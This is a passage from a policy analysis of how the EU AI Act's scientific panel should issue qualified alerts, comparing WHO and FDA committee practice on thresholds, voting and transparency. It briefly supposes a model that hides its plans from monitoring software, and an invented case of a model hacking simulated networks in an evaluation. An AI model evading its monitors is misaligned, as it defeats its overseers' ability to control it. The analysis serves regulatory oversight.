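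The words "concrete identifiable" restrict the panel more. Members should be able to name the model, the harm, the people likely to suffer it and roughly how the model would cause it. This excludes general warnings that advanced AI may escape human control and complaints about a company's careless attitude to safety. The panel can still warn of harm that has yet to happen, for example that criminals could use a model to attack hospitals.

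Loss of control is harder to fit into these words. Suppose tests show that a model can hide its plans from the software that monitors it. The finding is about a specific model and other researchers can check it, but it does not show who would be hurt or how. The people drafting the alert would have to connect it to a particular use, such as a bank giving the model access to its payment systems and relying on that software to monitor it.

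It is also slightly unclear whether the panel can use this ground for a model outside the systemic-risk class. Article 90(1) and the matching passage of the preamble, the European Commission's *Recital 163*, cover any general-purpose model. But Article 90(3) requires the alert to give a contact for the provider of the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk concerned". A company with a smaller model could argue that the panel has no power to issue an alert about it. This argument is weak because one purpose of an alert is to bring unclassified models into the class.

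### How a smaller model can qualify

A model trained with more than 10^25 operations meets the Article 51 ground almost automatically. For a model trained with fewer, the panel has to suspect that it has high-impact capabilities or is equivalent to models that do.

The rule on equivalent models is circular if read literally. In the wording on ai-act-law.eu, such a model qualifies "based on a decision of the Commission", so the panel could not suspect that a model met this condition until the Commission had decided that it did. The preamble allows a reading that avoids this problem, because it refers to the criteria "that would lead to a classification".

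Those criteria are in Annex XIII. They cover the size of the model and its training data, the computation used in training, the kinds of input and output the model handles (biological sequences, for example), its benchmark results, its level of autonomy, the tools it can use and its reach in the market. Under the text Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a model has a high impact on the EU market, unless shown otherwise, once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

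The annex sets no weights or minimum scores for these criteria, apart from that figure for business users. A model trained with half the threshold amount of computation could therefore qualify because it works for hours without supervision and uses other software well, and a fairly weak model could qualify because thousands of firms depend on it.

The panel can also raise a model's status long after its release. In Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, legislators accepted that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market. Customers may connect it to tools the company never tested it with.

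The Act does not make clear whether a model has to match the most advanced models in general or only in one dangerous field. The second reading would allow an alert about a model that is mediocre at law and medicine but excellent at breaking into computers. This reading fits the purpose of the Act better, though a company would contest it.

### What an alert must contain and who prepares it

Article 90(3) requires an alert to contain at least:

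- a point of contact at the provider
- a description of the relevant facts and the panel's reasons
- any other information the panel considers relevant, including what it gathered itself

A single page could meet these requirements. The drafters do not have to estimate how likely or large the harm is, discuss other explanations of the evidence or recommend a response. They would be wise to do all of this anyway, because the AI Office's two-week period for handling an alert begins only when the alert is complete, and the office can ask for more information. The European Commission's implementing regulation allows the panel to correct, modify or withdraw an alert later, so the panel does not have to settle every detail before sending one.

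Members who start an alert without a request from the AI Office get travel expenses but no pay. A testing organisation may already pay a member it employs to do such work. Unpaid alerts may therefore come mostly from members whose employers have close ties to AI companies, and those members are the most exposed to complaints about conflicts of interest.

The AI Office could fix much of this cheaply by giving the panel a standing request to watch for certain dangers, such as dangerous cyber capabilities, and appointing a paid team to do it. The early work on many alerts would then be part of a task the office had requested. But officials would have more influence over which dangers the scientists looked for.

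### The WHO's three criteria

The WHO defines an international health emergency as an extraordinary event that poses a health risk to other countries through international spread and may require a coordinated international response. This test is stricter than the EU's because the WHO committee must advise that all three conditions are met, whereas the EU panel needs only reason to suspect that one ground for an alert applies.

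The WHO's committees have not applied the test consistently. *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020) covers all 66 statements that committees had issued on nine events, from swine flu in 2009 to the start of COVID-19. It records which criteria each statement mentioned or implied and how the committee justified its view.

| Criterion | A case where it counted as met | A case where similar facts did not count |
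|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary event | Zika, partly because doctors knew so little about the virus | MERS, a new virus with similar gaps in knowledge |
| Risk of international spread | Polio, partly because of the coming Hajj pilgrimage to Mecca | MERS, where the committee did not cite the Hajj as adding to the risk |
| Need for a coordinated response | Ebola in West Africa, which needed international coordination | Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in early 2018, because the existing response was "rapid and comprehensive" |

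Committees also differed on whether they needed all three criteria. When the Zika committee recommended declaring an emergency in February 2016, its statement did not mention international spread or the need for a coordinated response. Later that year, the yellow fever committee saw a risk to other countries and a need for more international support, but advised against declaring an emergency.

Mullen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only the published statements, so the committees may have reasoned more carefully in private. But private reasoning would do little to help a government understand why one outbreak had qualified and another had not. The researchers' main proposal was that every statement should give the evidence for and against each criterion separately.

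Committees have since explained their decisions more fully. Hemmat, Amri and Eisenkraft Klein (2025), in *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*, examined 101 statements issued up to November 2023. They found the same inconsistency, but the average statement had grown from about 1,000 words before COVID-19 to about 3,000 since. The 2022 mpox committee was the first to discuss all three criteria clearly. Fuller reasons make inconsistent decisions much easier to notice, though they don't guarantee consistency.

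### Ebola in 2018 and 2019

The clearest example of the problem is the Ebola outbreak that began in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018. The Emergency Committee considered it in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019, and each time advised against declaring an emergency. At the first two meetings, the committee thought the virus might reach neighbouring countries but was unlikely to go further. Under the treaty, however, spread to a neighbouring country counts as international spread.

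By the meeting of 14 June 2019, there had been 2,108 cases and 1,411 deaths, and infected people had crossed into Uganda. In WHO's *Emergency Committee press conference* (2019), the acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, said the outbreak was an extraordinary event with a risk of international spread. But the committee believed formal recommendations from WHO would not improve the response, so it concluded the outbreak did not meet all three criteria.

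The committee had in effect considered whether a declaration would help, although the treaty's test is whether an event potentially requires a coordinated international response. A journalist suggested that a declaration might at least help to raise money, since the WHO had received less than half of the $98 million it needed for February to July. Aavitsland replied that declaring an emergency for that purpose would be "a misuse of the instrument".

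Five weeks later, the committee changed its mind. Confirmed or probable cases had risen by about a fifth, to 2,512, and one infected man had travelled by bus to Goma, a large city on the border with Rwanda. As far as officials knew, he had not infected anyone there, and the WHO still rated the global risk as low. The WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2019) cites the danger of spread from Goma, renewed transmission in another city and the murder of two health workers. It also criticises other countries for not providing enough money or staff. The Director-General declared an emergency the same day, 17 July, more than eleven months after the outbreak began.

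A case in Goma was important new evidence because about 15,000 people crossed from there into Rwanda every day. But it mainly concerned the risk of spread, which the committee had already accepted in June. The committee had decided then that a different criterion, the need for a coordinated response, was not met, and the evidence on that had changed much less.

The committee had a sensible reason to hesitate. Governments sometimes respond to a declaration by closing borders, which damages the affected country's economy and pushes travellers onto unmonitored routes. Mullen and colleagues argue that committees should assess only the criteria and leave such political effects to others. They are right that the treaty's criteria do not include these effects. But experts would probably struggle to ignore them in practice, and a committee that cannot weigh them openly may stretch the criteria instead.

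Article 90 permits the EU panel to issue an alert but does not require it to. Its members can therefore record that they have reason to suspect a danger without having to issue an alert, and then discuss separately whether an alert would do more good than harm.

The WHO handled the next large Ebola outbreak in the same region very differently. On 17 May 2026, with only ten laboratory-confirmed cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, the Director-General declared an emergency. According to WHO (2026), this was the first time a Director-General had done so before convening a committee. The committee met two days later and agreed.

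WHO's statement *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) is a good model for an alert. It addresses each of the three criteria and states that the true number of infections was unknown. It then explains why the outbreak was probably much larger than the official count: eight of the first 13 samples were positive, and two patients in Uganda's capital had no apparent link to each other. When a further test ruled out a reported case in Kinshasa, the WHO publicly corrected the statement but did not change its conclusion.

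### Who writes the question

FDA staff set the standard of proof for each advisory committee meeting by how they word the questions, whereas the WHO has a standing test. In November 2020, the agency's neurology committee considered aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that appeared to have succeeded in one trial and had failed in another. The members had to vote on whether the successful trial, considered without regard to the other, gave strong evidence that the drug worked. Eight of the eleven voted no, one voted yes and two were uncertain. Some members objected to the question because answering it meant disregarding much of the evidence.

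The EU panel's drafters are free of that pressure when they start an alert themselves, but they have to write a good question without help. A good question is narrow enough to test, such as "Can a customer with an ordinary account use this model to take over a company's network without expert help?" The panel's 60 members could each interpret a broader question, such as "Is this model dangerous?", differently.

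### How likely the danger has to be

The law does not give a probability of danger at which the panel should send an alert. One way to find a reasonable figure is to compare the losses from the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the danger is real. A false alarm causes a loss F. Failing to send an alert about a real danger causes a net loss M, which is the harm an alert would have prevented minus the burden of the alert and the action that follows it.

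The expected cost of a mistaken alert is (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of mistaken silence is p × M. The panel should therefore send an alert when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + M)

M is usually much smaller than the total damage, because an alert may not prevent that damage. Despite the early declaration in May 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo had reported about 5,000 Ebola cases by 18 August, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). The committee blamed armed conflict, distrust of the authorities and poor coverage of basic measures such as tracing patients' contacts.

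Suppose a dangerous model would cause €1 billion of damage in Europe, and an alert that leads to an inquiry has a one-in-ten chance of preventing it. The alert would then prevent €100 million of damage on average. The table shows how the threshold for an alert depends on the response it triggers. All the figures are invented.

| What follows the alert | Harm prevented, on average | F | M | Send an alert if p is above |
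|---|---|---|---|---|
| A confidential inquiry | €100 million | €1 million | €99 million | 1% |
| An inquiry that becomes public and drives customers away | €100 million | €25 million | €75 million | 25% |
| Immediate withdrawal of the model | €1 billion | €300 million | €700 million | 30% |

The EU's arrangement is closest to the top row. Under Article 90(2), an alert lets the Commission use its powers "for the purpose of assessing the matter". A false alarm mainly takes up officials' time and leaves the company with legal fees, at least while the alert stays confidential. F is much higher for a WHO declaration, which is public immediately and may lead governments to overreact, so some of the committees' caution makes sense.

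Under a 1% threshold, the panel would be right to send an alert about every model with a 2% chance of being dangerous, even though about 49 of every 50 such alerts would be false alarms. Officials with a small staff would soon start to read the alerts less carefully.

F should include this loss of attention. Suppose each false alarm lowers the chance that the panel's next justified alert prevents the damage from 10% to 9%. With €1 billion at stake, that costs another €10 million, so F rises from €1 million to €11 million. M stays at €99 million, because an alert about a real danger does not harm the panel's reputation. The threshold rises from 1% to 11/110, or 10%. A panel that explained its uncertainty in each alert might lose less credibility when one proved wrong, and could then use a lower threshold.

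The formula also assumes that a panel that stays silent can't issue an alert later, but members can wait a month and decide again. Suppose four more weeks of testing would show for certain whether the danger was real, but the delay would cut the chance of preventing the damage from 10% to 8%. Waiting would then cost €20 million if the danger was real, while an immediate alert would cost €11 million if it was not. The panel should issue an alert immediately only if p is above 11/31, or about 35%.

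The argument for waiting to issue an alert is strong when better evidence is on its way, but weak when that evidence is in the company's files. The panel may need the AI Office's help to get it, and an alert is one of the best ways to secure that help.

Very large dangers cause a different problem. If the possible damage were €1 trillion and nothing else changed from the top row of the table, the threshold would fall to one in 100,000. Almost any model would meet it, since someone can always imagine a way for the model to cause a catastrophe. The legal wording helps because, however large the imagined harm, it still requires members to have a fact that gives them reason to suspect it and a concrete account of how it would happen.

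Panel members will disagree about all these numbers, but writing them down would at least show whether two members disagree about the model or about how much a false alarm matters.

### An invented case

Suppose a company sells a general-purpose model called Tern throughout the EU. Tern has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens (word fragments). Training a model of the usual design takes about six operations per parameter per token, so Tern required about 6 × 10^24 operations, 60% of the threshold. It has 3,000 business users in the EU. The Act therefore does not presume that Tern has high-impact capabilities or a high impact on the market, and the company has not treated it as a systemic-risk model.

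An independent laboratory buys an ordinary account and instructs Tern to break into 40 simulated company networks without human help. Tern takes full control of 14. One of the most advanced models, which is in the systemic-risk class, takes control of 16 of the same networks, and the best free model the laboratory could find takes control of two. Two panel members learn of the results and draft an alert.

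| Part of the alert | What the draft contains | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | The company's legal representative in the EU | None |
| Grounds | A concrete risk of serious cyberattacks, and capabilities equivalent to those of a systemic-risk model | Tern may be equivalent in only one field |
| Facts | Control of 14 networks out of 40, compared with 16 and two for the other models | The test was small, and nobody was defending the networks |
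| Reasons | Criminals could buy the same access today and attack poorly protected organisations, such as small hospitals, in several member states | Nobody has reported such an attack |
| Annex XIII | Tern's autonomy, use of tools and test results | Its computation and number of business users are both below the thresholds |
| Uncertainties | The total computation, the company's own test results and any recent change to the safeguards | The company may complain that nobody asked it first |
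| Proposed action | A request for information, followed by a decision on designation | The AI Office may prefer an informal conversation |
| Evidence | Full test records, sent through the secure interface | Outsiders cannot check records that are too sensitive to publish |

The test was small, but it still provides useful evidence on the first ground. With 14 successes in 40 attempts, Tern's true success rate on networks of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 50%. The laboratory therefore cannot say whether Tern is better or worse than the advanced model, which weakens any claim that the two match. But the gap between Tern and the free model is very unlikely to be due to chance. That gap is important for the first ground because an alert would prevent little harm if criminals could get the same help from a free model.

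The lack of defenders is a more serious weakness. Real companies have staff and software that may notice an intruder, so the results probably overstate what Tern could do in practice. They are better evidence about small organisations with nobody watching their networks, so the draft should limit its claim to those.

The computation estimate could help the drafters. It covers only the main stage of training, but under the Act's preamble, work done before release to improve the model, such as fine-tuning and generating artificial training data, also counts. If the company used more than 4 × 10^24 operations on such work, Tern's total is above 10^25 and the presumption applies. The AI Office could settle this by asking the company.

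The order of the proposed actions also matters. Tern is not yet in the systemic-risk class, so the company could easily object if drafters demanded an immediate evaluation of its systemic risks under Article 92. Proposing a request for information and then designation would avoid that objection.

Suppose the drafters accept the figures used above and put the probability of real danger at 30%. That is well over the 10% threshold for a panel that worries about its credibility, but slightly below 35%, so they should wait if four more weeks would settle the matter. The laboratory offers to repeat the test within that time with people defending the networks. This would not settle the matter, because it would show how Tern performs against defenders but not how much computation went into it or what the company's own testers found. The drafters should therefore ask their colleagues to approve the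 alert now, and correct or withdraw it if the new test weakens their case.

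## Voting on an alert and recording disagreement

Article 18(1) of the European Commission's implementing regulation requires "a decision by at least a simple majority of the members" for every alert. This means a majority of everyone on the panel, so when all 60 seats are filled, an alert needs 31 votes. The two members who drafted the invented alert about Tern therefore need 29 more. Abstaining, falling ill or missing the deadline has the same effect as voting no, so a draft with 30 votes in favour and two against would fail.

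If 45 members take part, 69% of them have to support the alert. If only 35 take part, 89% have to support it. Proxy votes probably cannot make up for absences, because Article 10 forbids members to delegate their responsibilities. A vacant seat should hinder an alert less than an absent member does. If three members had resigned and the Commission had not yet replaced them, the panel would have 57 members and 29 votes would be enough.

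The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, recommended a simple majority in its comments on the draft rules. It wanted to leave room for experts from elsewhere while ensuring that those from the EU and its closest partners kept the casting vote. Nationals of EU or EEA countries make up 49 of the 60 members, well over half. Judging by the nationalities on the European Commission's list of members, any 31 votes must come from people of at least 12 countries, so a small group of countries can't push an alert through.

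### Counting silence as consent

Diplomats often use a silence procedure for texts they expect nobody to dispute. A proposal passes unless someone objects by a deadline. In the strict version, a single objection stops the proposal. In a looser version, everyone who stays silent counts as a supporter.

Suppose 20 panel members support an alert, eight object and 32 do not reply.

| Method | Result |
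|---|---|
| Ordinary vote under Article 18 | Fails, with 20 of the 31 votes it needs |
| Silence procedure that one objection can stop | Fails |
| Silence procedure that counts silence as support | Passes by 52 to eight |

Article 8 requires the panel's rules of procedure to cover voting, "including through silence procedure", but does not specify which version of that procedure the panel may use or for which decisions. Supporters of an alert could argue that the regulation treats silence as a way of voting and makes no exception for alerts. The company would reply that Article 18 requires a decision by 31 members, and that the silence of 32 members who may never have opened the email is not a decision. The company probably has the better argument, because the Commission justified the majority requirement by the consequences an alert could have for a provider.

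The panel's rules of procedure would settle whether silence counts as agreement, but the European Commission does not appear to have published any, and its account of the panel's meeting on 23 November 2026 does not mention them. The panel could sensibly treat silence as agreement for minutes and routine technical advice. For alerts, it would be safer to ask each member for an explicit yes or no and telephone anyone who has not answered.

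### Why 60 judges can be better than one

The usual argument for requiring many votes comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published it in 1785. Suppose an alert is justified, and each panel member, judging independently, has a 60% chance of recognising this. One member alone would get it right 60% of the time. With three members, at least two get it right with a probability of:

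0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648, or about 65%

The first term is the chance that all three are right. The other is the chance that exactly two are right, which can happen in three ways. The same sum for 31 or more votes out of 60 is:

Σ C(60, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4⁶⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 31 to 60 = 0.93

Here C(60, k) is the number of ways to choose which k members vote yes. So 60 people who are each right only slightly more than half the time can together reach the right answer 93% of the time, because their separate mistakes mostly cancel out.

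The result depends heavily on turnout. If 15 members don't vote and the other 45 are just as good at judging, the chance that a justified alert gets 31 votes falls from 93% to 14%. Low turnout mainly blocks alerts when the evidence is hard to judge. If each member has an 80% chance of recognising a justified alert, 45 voters will still approve it more than 97% of the time.

Adding members makes a panel less accurate if each member is more likely to be wrong than right. If each has a 45% chance of recognising a justified alert, perhaps because a company has persuaded many of them that a misleading test is sound, the full panel will approve the alert only 18% of the time.

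Panel members also differ in expertise. Suppose an alert concerns biological weapons, and four members know the subject well enough to be right 90% of the time while the other 56 are guessing. The panel will approve a justified alert about 61% of the time, so asking just one of the four would be much more reliable.

Members also have to answer the same question. If all 60 thought Tern had a 30% chance of being dangerous, they might all reject the statement "Tern is dangerous" but accept "We have reason to suspect that Tern is dangerous". Article 90 requires only reason to suspect, so the ballot should use those words.

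### When most members rely on three readers

Condorcet's calculation assumes that members make their mistakes independently. That is unlikely when an alert relies on confidential company documents, because most members have to base their votes on what the rapporteur and two contributors tell them.

Suppose each of the three readers has a 60% chance of being right, and their report gives the majority view. The report will be right 65% of the time. Some of their colleagues vote as the report recommends, and the rest judge for themselves, each with the same 60% chance of being right.

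| Members who vote with the report, including its authors | Chance that a justified alert passes |
|---|---|
| None, because everyone judges independently | 93% |
| 10 | 80% |
| 20 | 65% |
| 30 or more | 65% |

If 30 members follow the report, it determines the result almost by itself. If the report wrongly advises against an alert, the other 30 members cannot reach the 31 votes needed. If it supports an alert, its followers need only one more vote, which they are nearly certain to get. The report is almost as decisive with only 20 followers.

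The figures are less discouraging if reading the documents makes people much better judges. If each of the three readers has an 80% chance of being right, their majority view is right 90% of the time, and colleagues who defer to it completely do almost as well as 60 independent members would. Deferring to specialists would also have helped in the biological weapons case. But the votes of members who defer add almost no evidence. AI Office staff who receive an alert with 55 supporters might think that 55 scientists have confirmed the danger, when three have read the files and 52 have trusted them. The three readers could also all make the same mistake, for instance because the company left out a test none of them knew about.

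The panel could preserve some independence by having the three readers write separate assessments before they compare notes. The readers could share the facts they are allowed to disclose, ask their colleagues to record a provisional probability, and then share their conclusions. A large shift in the probabilities after that last step would show how much the readers' conclusions influenced the final vote.

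But all 60 members could read evidence that did not come through the Commission, such as the independent laboratory's test records on Tern, if the laboratory agreed to share them. The AI Office would learn more from votes based on that evidence than from votes based on a confidential file, even if the file contained better evidence.

### What the FDA learned about the order of voting

FDA advisory committees used to vote one member at a time, so the last to vote had heard everyone else's answer. Around 2007, the agency proposed simultaneous voting to keep members from influencing each other, according to The Gray Sheet's *FDA Proposes Changes To Advisory Committee Voting Procedures*. Under the system the FDA adopted, members press a button at the same time, and then each states their vote and reasons aloud for the record.

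How often members copied each other is hard to measure, because experts who see the same strong evidence tend to agree anyway. In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, the economists Newham and Midjord (2019) used the change in procedure to separate copying from independent agreement, since nobody can copy a vote they haven't seen. Their data, described in an earlier version, *Herd Behavior in FDA Committees* (2018), contained more than ten thousand votes cast under the two systems.

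The researchers built a statistical model in which each expert forms a private view of the drug and votes for it if the evidence seems strong enough. In the version on their poster, also called *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, some experts consider only their own view, and others also consider earlier votes. The researchers estimated the share of each type by finding the mix that best explained the votes under both systems.

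About half of the experts were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. Experts did so in only about 9% of the votes in the one-by-one system, because the earlier votes often agreed with their own view or were too evenly divided to change it. On a committee of 12, that is about one vote per question, which is enough to decide a close question or make a narrow majority look more convincing than it is.

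As expected, unanimous votes became less common after the change, falling from about 45% of questions to 26%. Congress also tightened the rules on conflicts of interest that year, which may have changed who sat on the committees and caused some of the fall. The 9% figure also depends on the model's assumptions about how experts learn from each other.

Copying other members' votes can be sensible. A heart surgeon who hears three statisticians reject a trial's analysis may well cast a better vote by following them. But the agency then counts four objections when only three people have found a fault themselves. Simultaneous voting keeps the count informative, and members can still learn from the statisticians in the discussion beforehand.

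The order in which members speak during that discussion may also affect how they vote. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined one FDA panel's contested votes on heart and circulatory devices between 1997 and 2005, when the panel used both voting methods. Members whose seats made them speak later were more often in the losing minority under both methods. One possible explanation is that early speakers set the terms of the debate, leaving little time for later speakers to change anyone's mind. The study covered a single panel, and its evidence was weaker for simultaneous votes than for sequential ones, so it does not establish how large the effect would be elsewhere. A chair who wants to guard against the effect can easily change who speaks first.

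Dissent also depends on who sits on the panel. *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* (Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues, 2022) found that experienced and talkative members were more likely to vote against the majority, as were members who were neither doctors nor biostatisticians. Panels with more biostatisticians agreed more often. The EU panel's lawyers and philosophers might therefore be more willing to disagree. The FDA study doesn't show whether the dissenters were right.

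The EU panel has 60 members in many countries, so it will probably vote online, perhaps over several days. If members voted by replying to a shared email thread, they would recreate the system the FDA abandoned. A form that hides the running total until the deadline would avoid this with almost no extra effort. A silence procedure gives members a reason to go along with the rest, because each doubter has to decide whether to be the one who holds up the decision.

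### The FDA's case for fewer votes

Robert Califf, who led the FDA until January 2025, wanted its committees to spend more time on discussion and less on voting. A yes-or-no vote treats a member who is nearly certain the same as one who could have gone either way. Two members may vote no because they dispute different parts of the evidence, and a third may vote yes but mean it only for the sickest patients. Investors and reporters tend to remember the count and forget the reasons, but the agency can use the reasons when it writes a drug's label or asks for another trial.

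One argument for voting is that without a vote, the agency gets to decide what its advisers thought. Officials can find a sentence in a six-hour transcript to support almost any decision. When the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in June 2021, the public could easily see that it had gone against its advisers, because only one of the eleven had voted that the successful trial gave strong evidence that the drug worked. A summary of "mixed views" would have made the disagreement much easier to play down.

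Requiring members to explain their votes, as the FDA already does, meets most of the objections to voting. This would take the EU panel more time, because 60 explanations are a lot to read, but two or three sentences each would be enough. Members could also state how likely they think the danger is, so that the AI Office could tell whether 31 supporters were confident or hesitant.

### How Emergency Committees report disagreement

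The International Health Regulations set no voting threshold for the WHO's Emergency Committees. Members talk in private, often by video call, and the chair looks for a view that most can accept. The WHO then publishes the committee's advice and reasons, usually without saying who disagreed.

The WHO's statements on emergency committee meetings have described disagreement in several ways. The COVID-19 committee was almost evenly split at its first meeting in January 2020, its chair, Didier Houssin, told reporters afterwards. The WHO's statement recorded "divergent views" and reported that some members thought it was too early to declare an emergency. The mpox committee also failed to agree in July 2022, but the statement on that meeting was more useful because it listed the arguments on each side.

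The same treaty also provides for Review Committees, which examine how well the regulations have worked. Under Article 52, a member who disagrees with the committee's findings can write a separate opinion giving reasons, which becomes part of the report. Members of an Emergency Committee do not have this right, even though their advice is more urgent.

When a panel reaches consensus in private, members can change their minds without embarrassment, and governments find it harder to lobby individuals whose positions they don't know. But a panel that seeks consensus may settle on waiting, because members who want to act now can usually accept another meeting next week more easily than those who want to wait can accept a declaration.

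A divided WHO Emergency Committee still advises the Director-General, who must then decide. An FDA committee that splits six to five also still informs the agency. But if the EU panel splits 30 to 30, it sends no alert, and the AI Office has nothing to respond to.

The panel's implementing regulation contains no right to dissent and does not require anyone to record a failed vote. If 30 scientists supported a warning and the vote failed, officials in the secretariat would probably know, but nothing would oblige the AI Office to respond to the scientists. The panel could partly address this in its rules of procedure by giving a minority of, say, 20 members the right to send the AI Office a signed memorandum. The memorandum would not be an alert or start the two-week period for handling one, but it would leave a record.

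The panel can attach dissenting opinions to an alert that passes, because Article 90 lets it include any information it considers relevant. A company would quote these dissents in court, but they would also help the Commission find the alert's weak points before acting and show that it had considered them.

### Lower thresholds for an alert

The same simple model can be used to compare other voting rules. Each voter has a 60% chance of supporting a justified alert and a 40% chance of supporting an unjustified one.

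| Votes required | Justified alerts that fail if all 60 vote | Unjustified alerts that pass if all 60 vote | Justified alerts that fail if 45 vote | Unjustified alerts that pass if 45 vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31, the current rule | 7% | 4% | 86% | Under 0.1% |
| More than half of the votes cast | 7% | 4% | 9% | 9% |
| 20, a third of the members | Under 0.1% | 88% | 1% | 32% |
| One | Almost none | Almost all | Almost none | Almost all |

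The current rule works well when every member votes, but when only 45 vote, it blocks most justified alerts in difficult cases. Counting only the votes cast would fix most of this problem. That change would need a quorum, perhaps 40 members, to prevent an alert from passing by three votes to two when only five members vote. Lowering the threshold to one-third would let through far too many mistaken alerts at full turnout.

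The model makes low thresholds look worse than they are. It assumes that every vote is a member's best guess, but members who knew that 20 votes were enough would probably think harder before voting for an alert. It also ignores how harmful each mistake is. If alerts stay confidential and the AI Office can dismiss a weak one in an afternoon, a third of the panel may be a reasonable threshold, and requests for documents already use it. A third would be a bad threshold if news of alerts regularly leaked.

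Letting a single member issue an alert, with colleagues' dissents attached, would be the fastest option. It would suit dangers that only one or two specialists understand, as in the biological weapons case, where the full panel did much worse than an expert acting alone. But it would also let one member who is mistaken or has a conflict of interest start a formal process against a company, perhaps a rival of their employer's client. The dissents would warn the AI Office about weak alerts only if enough colleagues had time to examine each alert, and most of them would be doing so unpaid.

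The Commission could change the threshold to a third of the members, or to a majority of votes cast, by amending the implementing regulation with the member states' approval. It is less clear whether the Commission could let a single member issue an alert. Article 90 gives the power to issue alerts to "the scientific panel", which suggests a collective decision, but Article 1 of the implementing regulation refers to arrangements for "the scientific panel and its members" to issue them. The first company affected by a single-member alert would have a strong reason to challenge its legality in court.

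## Meeting in public or in private

A panel that debates and votes in private can still publish its members' names, their declarations of interests, the evidence, a record of the discussion, and the final advice with any dissents. It can also publish some of these and withhold others. For instance, it could release all its evidence without revealing who said what about it.

### What each body publishes

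Article 12 of the European Commission's implementing regulation lists what the secretariat must put on a public website "without undue delay". Article 13 forbids members from revealing confidential information they acquire through the panel's work.

| | EU scientific panel | WHO Emergency Committee | FDA advisory committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Online throughout the term, with CVs | Online, with job titles | Online before the meeting |
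| Interests | Members' full declarations, while they serve | A summary of any relevant interests | Waivers and the reasons for them, before the meeting, but not members' full financial forms |
| Evidence | Only the participants and conclusions of hearings | Whatever the committee's statement mentions | Briefing papers from the company and FDA staff, usually at least two working days before the meeting |
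| Discussion | A short news item listing the topics | A summary in the statement, usually without names | A live broadcast, then a transcript |
| Final advice and dissents | Opinions and recommendations, with exceptions; no rule on dissents | A statement, usually within days, that may describe disagreements | Each member's vote and reasons, announced at the meeting |

The WHO withheld most members' names during the 2009 pandemic but now publishes names, job titles and possible conflicts of interest, according to WHO's *Emergencies*. Its summaries of interests are shorter than the EU's forms, but unlike those forms, they include a judgment on whether the interests justify excluding anyone. For example, WHO's *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee* says that one adviser had consulted for three drug companies until 2007 and earned less than $7,000 from them that year, and then gives the WHO's conclusion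 that none of the interests listed justified exclusion. The EU secretariat could add a sentence like that to each declaration with very little work.

The WHO keeps its emergency committees' evidence and debate private but announces the result quickly. Committee members receive their documents through a private website, according to WHO slides (2023). WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee 2024* shows that the committee first met on 14 August 2024, the Director-General declared an emergency the same day, and formal recommendations to governments followed five days later.

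The FDA can broadcast its meetings partly because companies that want approval prepare a version of their data that the public may see.

The EU panel publishes the most about its members but the least about their views. Article 12 requires it to work "in a transparent manner" but does not mention minutes or public meetings. Two days after the panel met on 23 November 2026, the Commission published a few paragraphs listing the subjects discussed. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, took part in the panel's special meeting on loss of control on 9 October. That same day she publicly called the EU's rules adequate for dealing with rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). People outside the meeting could not tell whether the panel's members agreed with her, though they may well have.

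### Whether the Commission must publish an alert

Article 12 requires the secretariat to publish "opinions or recommendations provided in the fulfilment of tasks pursuant to Article 68(3)". It does not mention qualified alerts, so the public's right to see one depends on whether an alert counts as such an opinion or recommendation.

The case for publication starts with Article 68(3) of the AI Act, which lists alerting the AI Office to possible risks first among the panel's tasks (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Article 7(2) of the implementing regulation also implies that an alert is a task, since it refers to members preparing alerts "or other tasks". And a document in which 31 scientists explain why they suspect a danger is an opinion in the ordinary sense of the word.

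The regulation's text slightly favours publishing the alerts, but the secretariat decides first, and Commission officials seem unlikely to choose the reading that gives them less control. The Commission could argue against publication on the grounds that the regulation always calls these documents "qualified alerts", gives them their own chapter and requires a secure system for sending them. Article 7(5) also refers to tasks under "Article 68(3) and 90", as though alerts under Article 90 were something separate. The secure system is weak evidence, because a document that the secretariat will later publish in part still needs protection while it is being sent.

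The panel could settle this itself without waiting for a court. Article 8 says its rules of procedure must include rules that put Article 12 into effect, so they could state, if the secretariat agreed, that an alert counts as an opinion.

Even then, the secretariat could withhold anything that would disclose trade secrets, confidential business information or "strategic interests of the Union". The first two categories would normally cover a company's unpublished test results, the design of its safeguards and perhaps the amount of computation it used in training, but not what an outsider found by using the product as any customer could. In the invented alert about Tern, the laboratory's finding that the model took over 14 of 40 simulated networks is therefore not the company's secret.

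The regulation does not define "strategic interests of the Union", and the wording is odd because it covers disclosing a strategic interest, not harming one. The phrase presumably covers a weakness in European power stations that an AI model could exploit. The instructions that made Tern attack a network would be dangerous to publish but are not a trade secret, so the secretariat would probably have to rely on this phrase to withhold them. A less careful official might also use it to hide an alert that would complicate trade talks with the United States or embarrass a European company. Article 12 does not require the secretariat to give reasons for withholding information or to weigh the public's interest in knowing it.

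Members have some freedom to speak for themselves. The confidentiality duty in Article 13 covers only information they acquired through the panel or related work, so a member who tested a model at their university can publish the results. Telling a reporter that the panel has sent an alert is riskier, because the alert's existence may be confidential and the Commission can dismiss a member who breaches confidentiality.

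### What secrecy is supposed to protect

Openness lets outsiders look for bias and check the panel's reasoning. If the panel published the Tern alert, an outside security researcher might spot a flaw in the test that the members had missed, especially if few members know much about hacking.

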